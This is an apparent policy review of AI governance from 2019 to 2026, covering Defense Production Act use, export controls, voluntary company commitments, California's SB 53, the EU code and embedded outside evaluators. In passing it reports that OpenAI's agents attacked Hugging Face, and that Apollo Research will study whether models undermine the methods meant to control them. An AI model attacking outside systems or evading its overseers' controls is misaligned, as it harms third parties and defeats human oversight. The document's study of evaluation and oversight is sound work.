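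Prepublication screening did not appear, for a reason that Fischer and colleagues did not consider in their 2021 review. They thought screening would be unworkable because researchers were in the habit of publishing everything. Within two years, however, the leading companies had stopped publishing much of what mattered, so officials had less reason to ask them to withhold it. OpenAI, for example, cited both competition and safety when it left the model's size, hardware and training data out of its technical report on GPT-4.

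The clearest error in the forecasts concerned the Defense Production Act, and it became apparent after only 31 months. Fischer and colleagues had discussed the Act mainly as a way to get goods made, which suits chips better than software. But the Act also lets officials demand information about an industry, and the Commerce Department had for years used this power to survey suppliers of things like aircraft parts. Biden needed information about AI models, so he used the same power, which applies to software as well as to other products.

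The review's focus on national advantage made the power harder to notice, since a duty to report safety tests does not directly strengthen a country or weaken its rival. Its forecast also carried a condition, that the power was unlikely to be used without a substantial rise in security concerns. One could argue that ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 met this condition. But the review gave no way to tell when concerns had risen enough, so the condition could excuse almost any result, and it is fairer to count the forecast as a miss.

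Hegseth's threat was closer to the use they had found hard to imagine, because he wanted to make a company supply software on the government's terms. He did not carry out the threat, and no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed it. The Action Plan returned to the Act's original purpose by listing the Act's funding powers among the ways to pay for new manufacturing technology.

The list did not include the supply-chain label, although the 2018 law behind it already existed. Fischer and colleagues had said that their list was incomplete, and they named purchasing contracts, technical standards, and testing and evaluation methods as subjects for later research. These subjects became important. The safety institutes worked on testing, and the fight with Anthropic began over the terms of a contract. The omission of limits on American investment in China is easier to excuse, since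 Biden created them with emergency powers, which the review had left out.

### How Leung's first two forecasts fared

Leung's first forecast was that the state would increasingly restrict AI companies with tools such as export controls. It was right about the motive, the tool and the target country. Leung also expected controls to work poorly on software and to provoke strong opposition from companies. The only general control on AI models, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect, and Nvidia publicly attacked the rule.

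Leung was less accurate about who would bear the cost. Her forecast was about AI companies, but the chip controls mostly hurt sales at Nvidia and other hardware makers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic probably gained, since their Chinese competitors had fewer chips to train on. Governments mainly controlled microprocessors, which she had left out of her historical cases.

The word "increasingly" also fits 2025 poorly, because that year the government withdrew one large rule and began taking a share of the revenue from chip sales it had once forbidden. She could have anticipated this from the loosening of encryption controls that she describes in her own history. A government that wants both exports and secrecy may alternate between loosening and tightening its controls. Restrictions still grew over the whole period, so the forecast was mostly right.

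Leung's second forecast was that companies would split over working with the state. She expected companies that the public rarely noticed, or that cared less about public opinion, to supply the military even if a few famous ones refused on principle. Her examples in 2019 were mostly established defence contractors. Booz Allen Hamilton had an $886 million contract to help the government use machine learning, and Raytheon and BAE Systems had also won AI work. Another example was Anduril, a young defence company that had joined Project Maven.

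By 2026 the famous AI companies were also supplying the military. Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to military terms that their critics considered too loose, and Anthropic had sold Claude to the Pentagon before the two fell out. The companies did disagree about which uses to forbid. The forecast was right that they would not all refuse together, but wrong about which ones would hold back, since nearly all of them wanted the business.

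The most accurate part of Leung's forecast was her prediction, in the summary of her thesis, that AI companies would be "more pressured to serve national defense and security interests". Unlike Loral and Hughes in her aerospace case study, Anthropic fought the government in court, and by late September 2026 it had not accepted the Pentagon's terms.

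## How company commitments and law came to interact, 2023 to 2026

Governments mostly built on companies' own safety rules instead of replacing them. In 2023 the White House asked AI companies for voluntary promises, and by January 2026 California law required companies to publish a safety framework, which had been one of the main voluntary practices. The EU did something similar. The new laws set strict rules for disclosure and incident reports but let companies decide how much risk was acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and no law prevented this.

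### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September. O'Brien and Miller, reporting the announcement, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

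The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The first such regulation was Biden's order of October 2023, which the White House (2024) described as building on the commitments. The order turned the promise to share information into a duty to report safety tests, at least for the largest models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the voluntary commitments in place.

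At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise to publish their own frameworks by February 2025, explaining how they measured severe risks and what level they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed.

### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

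*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the 16 companies that had signed by then, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, had kept their promises. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

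The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information, and only those two had tested their models for every kind of risk on the White House's list. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

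A low score may mean that a company kept quiet about its work. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. High scores are uncertain too, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing before July 2023. OpenAI may have earned some of its points for things it would have done anyway. Some promises were too vague to check properly. For instance, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what would count as empowering them.

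Wang and colleagues therefore wanted future commitments to state exactly what a company must do and what evidence will show that it has done so. They suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, and a legislature could make that report mandatory.

### A safety framework becomes a legal duty

A frontier safety policy sets out what a company will do if its models become dangerous. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. It describes how it will test for that ability and which safeguards it must have before it goes further. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

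The policies sometimes affected what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and extra filters because its tests could not rule out that the model gave that kind of help with weapons. But not every company that had promised a policy wrote one. EA Crux Project's *Evals & Red-teaming* counted twelve companies with published policies, which would leave at least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories without one.

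California's legislature first passed a bill, SB 1047, that went well beyond requiring publication. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) described as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

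California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer must also publish a report before it releases a new frontier model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), and send the state's emergency services office its assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents.

The requirement to "implement" the framework makes the biggest difference. Suppose a company's framework says it tests every new model for whether it can help with cyber-attacks, but the company releases one without testing it. In 2024 the company would have broken a promise, and critics could have complained. Since January 2026 such a release also breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe, another law firm.

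The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

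| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to have a framework | Companies that signed | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Signatories with a model that could pose systemic risk, normally one trained on more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Publication | By February 2025 | Required; the company must review the framework yearly and explain important changes within 30 days | The Commission gets the full text; the public gets a summary where necessary |
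| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff who report dangers | No protection | Protection from retaliation and a right to sue | Protection under EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

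California's $1 million penalty is small even for the smallest developer the framework rule covers, at 0.2% of $500 million in annual revenue. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to rush, the expected fine had to exceed $20 million before careful testing became more profitable. SB 53 probably works more through embarrassment and evidence than through fines. When a company reports an incident, it creates an official, perhaps public, record that victims, journalists and legislators can use later.

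Newsom wanted other states to copy the law. In his signing statement he called it a blueprint, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law that gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

Officials may also be able to make a voluntary safeguard binding without passing a law. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a critical commentary, describes a 19-day government suspension in 2026 that ended after an agency reviewed and approved the thresholds of Anthropic's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic had introduced the filters voluntarily, but according to the commentary it can no longer loosen them on its own. If the account is right, the filters are now stricter than anything SB 53 requires, and the public had no part in setting them.

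### What companies could still take back

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, reasoning that stopping alone would do little good if its competitors carried on. It replaced them with regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety, both of which it can revise.

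Anthropic's explanation, which may well be sincere, is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. Even so, the promise lasted only until keeping it looked likely to put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The Seoul commitments contain a similar promise, but no government can enforce them.

SB 53 did not prevent the change, because it requires companies to follow their own frameworks but does not set the level of risk at which they must stop. In December 2025, Anthropic had also published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary document. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to promise less in the documents it covers and to put more ambitious commitments in other documents. There is no evidence that Anthropic dropped the pause for this reason, but other companies have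 the same incentive.

OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against SB 1047, and OpenAI wanted such rules to come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU code or had signed certain federal agreements as complying with state rules. The California Legislature's analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53.

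The disagreement then moved into election spending. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped back a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026, the same month it dropped its pause commitments.

### Outside evaluators move in

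By the summer of 2026 outsiders were testing the leading models, but companies controlled what the testers could publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more incidents followed. In September Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" as well.

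The White House responded with another set of promises. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord asks for four layers of checks. Outside evaluators would carry out some of them, and company boards would provide independent oversight. The accord mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, but federal policy on this point had hardly changed since the first White House commitments more than three years earlier.

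The accord had some effect on the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has begun work, and cites both the accord and the company's own earlier promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

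Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. Sizov (2026) explained on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

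The first large test came within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what was redacted, but cannot check the reasoning.

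Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and report to a government agency that can give the bank orders. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can only publish its findings, so it could not have ordered the company to slow down.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It has four assessors, each with its own subject:

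- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
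- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

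Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager skipped a safety test. If no document records the decision, as is often the case with informal decisions, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot report what the engineer said. It can report that OpenAI refused a request and that the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but fairly judged that the published terms fell short of what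 Altman had promised in September.

Nobody has settled who should pay for the work either. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for it. Anthropic wants evaluators who do not depend on the company they evaluate, but a business with a large contract could lose it by displeasing its client. Clark and Hadfield faced the same problem with private regulators and relied on government licensing to keep the regulators honest, but no government licenses AI evaluators. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

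### Asking for a law, and a lawsuit over asking to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei asked for legislation that would make several of these practices compulsory. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government would be able to block a dangerous training run. Amodei opposed a general pause, but under his proposal a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

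Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. It has some merit, since Anthropic already writes risk reports and hosts evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a competitor that does neither. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would give the others time to catch up. Legislators can also reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers, as California did with its framework rule. Amodei's motives don't determine whether the proposals are good policy, but the details of who must comply deserve more suspicion because a competitor helped draft them.

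Antitrust law is another obstacle for companies that want to slow down together, because it forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

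The suit may fail, because several executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of an agreement, but it still makes joint restraint riskier. If two rivals each promise to spend three more months on testing, their products may be safer but will reach customers three months later, and a lawyer for those customers can describe the delay as a conspiracy. OpenAI could face the same problem if it followed the clause in its Charter about stopping competition with a rival close to AGI.

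A government can remove the antitrust problem by requiring every company to wait or by making clear which kinds of cooperation are allowed. If the law requires waiting, there is no private agreement to challenge, and American courts generally protect companies that ask for such a law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until companies have that requirement or clear guidance, antitrust law discourages some of the cooperation that safety researchers have wanted since 2018.

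### Company leadership and ethics washing after eight years

In 2018 Leung argued that companies should lead on governing AI, at least at first, because they understood it better than officials did and had their own reasons to behave well. Later events have supported the first reason. Officials in California and Brussels could draw on safety frameworks that companies had been writing and revising for two years. Companies also had internal evaluators before any law required them.

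Her claim about incentives has held up less well. Companies scored well on the White House commitments where openness helped their business and badly where it did not. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when competition made pausing a disadvantage, and Altman's offer of access shrank within about two months. Companies helped work out what a rule might contain, but this record gives little reason to rely on them, without outside pressure, to keep a rule that hurts their business.

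Critics of ethics washing suspected that companies made promises to avoid law. If so, the promises failed to prevent it in California and Europe, where legislators used the voluntary frameworks as a draft. The suspicion looks more plausible in Washington, where the administration responded to the incidents of 2026 by asking the companies to regulate themselves. OpenAI signed the White House and Seoul commitments and opposed SB 1047. It may have wanted to avoid binding rules, or it may have sincerely preferred one national law to fifty state laws.

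In 2018, Ben Wagner judged company efforts by whether they had independent oversight and open decision-making. By those criteria, METR's role at Anthropic is more serious than anything companies offered in the 2010s, including Google's advisory council.

### Whether researchers lost influence

Leung also expected researchers to lose influence. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) seems at first to contradict her. In this statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

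By September the heads of the leading companies were also calling for a slowdown. But the attack on Hugging Face had become public in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much the employees' statement contributed. The 2018 petition against Project Maven was a clearer case of influence, because staff opposed their own managers and Google gave up future business. In 2026 some managers signed the employees' statement, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The request went to a government, and granting it would not have put any one company at a disadvantage to the others.

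Individual researchers who came into conflict with their employer did worse. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three disputed this. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how those communications were handled. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

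Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, three specialists in a scarce field could not keep their jobs, and that year Google's employees failed to stop a military contract much like the ones they had objected to in 2018. Leung was right about researchers' power over their employers, but she did not foresee that some researchers would gain influence from outside the companies, as METR's staff have under a contract that lets them publish.

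California's whistleblower rules might restore some of the employees' bargaining power, but they are narrow. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who speaks freely to one needs the company's permission or the protection of other laws.
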